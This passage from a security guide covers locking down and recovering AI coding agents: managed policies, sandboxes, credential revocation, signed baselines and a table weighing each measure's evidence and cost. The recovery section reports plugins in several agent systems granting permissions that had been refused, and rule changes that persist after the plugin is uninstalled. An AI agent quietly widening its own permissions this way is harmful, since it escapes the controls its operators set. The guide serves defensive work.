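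- **Correct the policy.** Setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the console policy brings back the deny rules and the sandbox. It also makes Claude Code ignore the `rm` rule again, and the developer deletes it.
- **Accept auto mode and pin it.** In Anthropic's study the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and the sandbox is now back on. When policies merge, Claude Code reads the default mode only from the highest-ranked source, so `auto` has to go in the console policy. The administrator writes `manual` in the file, where it affects only the tenth laptop.
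- **Roll back the MCP server.** Nobody asked for an upload tool, and the previous version still does everything the team needs.

The administrator doesn't roll back Claude Code, because the main fault was in the console and an older version would lack recent security fixes. The team repeats the tests, confirms that all four forbidden actions fail on every laptop, and signs a new baseline.

### Recovery after an incident

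If the test server had instead recorded a connection that nobody on the team could explain, the first step would be to stop the agent, along with any background or hosted sessions and any service that could restart it. Changing a policy isn't a reliable way to do this. Anthropic warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a new policy, and that requiring a newer version doesn't end a session already running.

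Before repairing anything, the team should copy the settings and logs to another machine, because repairs can destroy evidence. For example, OpenClaw keeps five backups of its configuration and rotates them after every change, including those made by the repair command. A few repair attempts could therefore delete the last good copy.

Next, the team should revoke the agent's credentials before restoring its settings, because a key that somebody has already copied would still work after the settings were restored. The team should replace every credential the agent could read, because logs may not show every one it used. The list from step 1 makes this much quicker. In OpenClaw the operator has to do most of this by hand, since `security audit --fix` doesn't replace tokens, passwords or API keys.

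The team can then restore the settings from the signed baseline rather than from the newest backup on the machine, which may already contain the harmful change.

Reinstalling the agent usually isn't enough, because many of the files that affect it are outside the program. The team should check these places:

- user, project and local settings, including hooks and lists of MCP servers
- instruction files and saved memories
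- plugins, scheduled tasks and the scripts that run when a shell starts
- the settings of other agents on the same machine
- the repository, since a harmful file committed there returns with the next clone

Removing a plugin doesn't necessarily undo its changes. Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code can't identify or reverse a rule change after the user uninstalls the plugin that made it. In two other agent systems, DeepSeek Harness and Koishi, a plugin granted a permission the system had previously refused, and the permission remained after the plugin stopped. Starting a new container may not clear old data either. One platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested kept data from one container instance to the next.

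Marking a suspect repository as untrusted is a fairly safe way to inspect it with Codex. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex then skips the project's own configuration, hooks and rules. The user's hooks still load, so the team should check those first.

Finally, the team should repeat the three tests before giving the agent any new credentials. The order of these recovery steps comes from general security practice, not from experiments on agents.

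### Evidence and costs

The evidence for the different measures varies a good deal, as do their costs.

| Measure | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Experiment by Hagverdiyev | Someone has to work out what each task needs |
| Deny rules in managed settings | Tests by Fei and colleagues | Exceptions have to go through an administrator |
| A sandbox that protects settings files | Tests by Fei and colleagues | Some development tools stop working |
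| Removing unused permissions | Usage data shows growth, but nobody has measured the benefit | Some prompts come back |
| A signed baseline | General practice, plus documented changes to defaults | Scripts to maintain and false alarms to review |
| The three tests | General practice, supported by the IBM penetration tests | A few minutes for each machine |

The time required depends mainly on how much the team automates. If the tests and their controls take five minutes on each laptop (an assumed figure), a team of ten needs 50 minutes for each round. That is reasonable once a month but not for a product that changes almost daily, so the team would have to either script the tests or install most updates in batches and handle urgent security fixes separately.

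Strict settings can also break features in ways that are hard to diagnose. Cowork relies on allow rules to write to the folders a user has connected, and `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` discards those rules. In a session that asks before edits, Cowork can't show the prompt, so Claude reports every write as blocked. This looks to the user like a folder problem, but the cause is a company-wide policy. An administrator can fix this by adding an allow rule for those folders to the policy.

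Such repairs are worth making quickly, because a developer who can't save a file may switch to another agent that the company has never audited and that Claude Code's managed settings don't cover.
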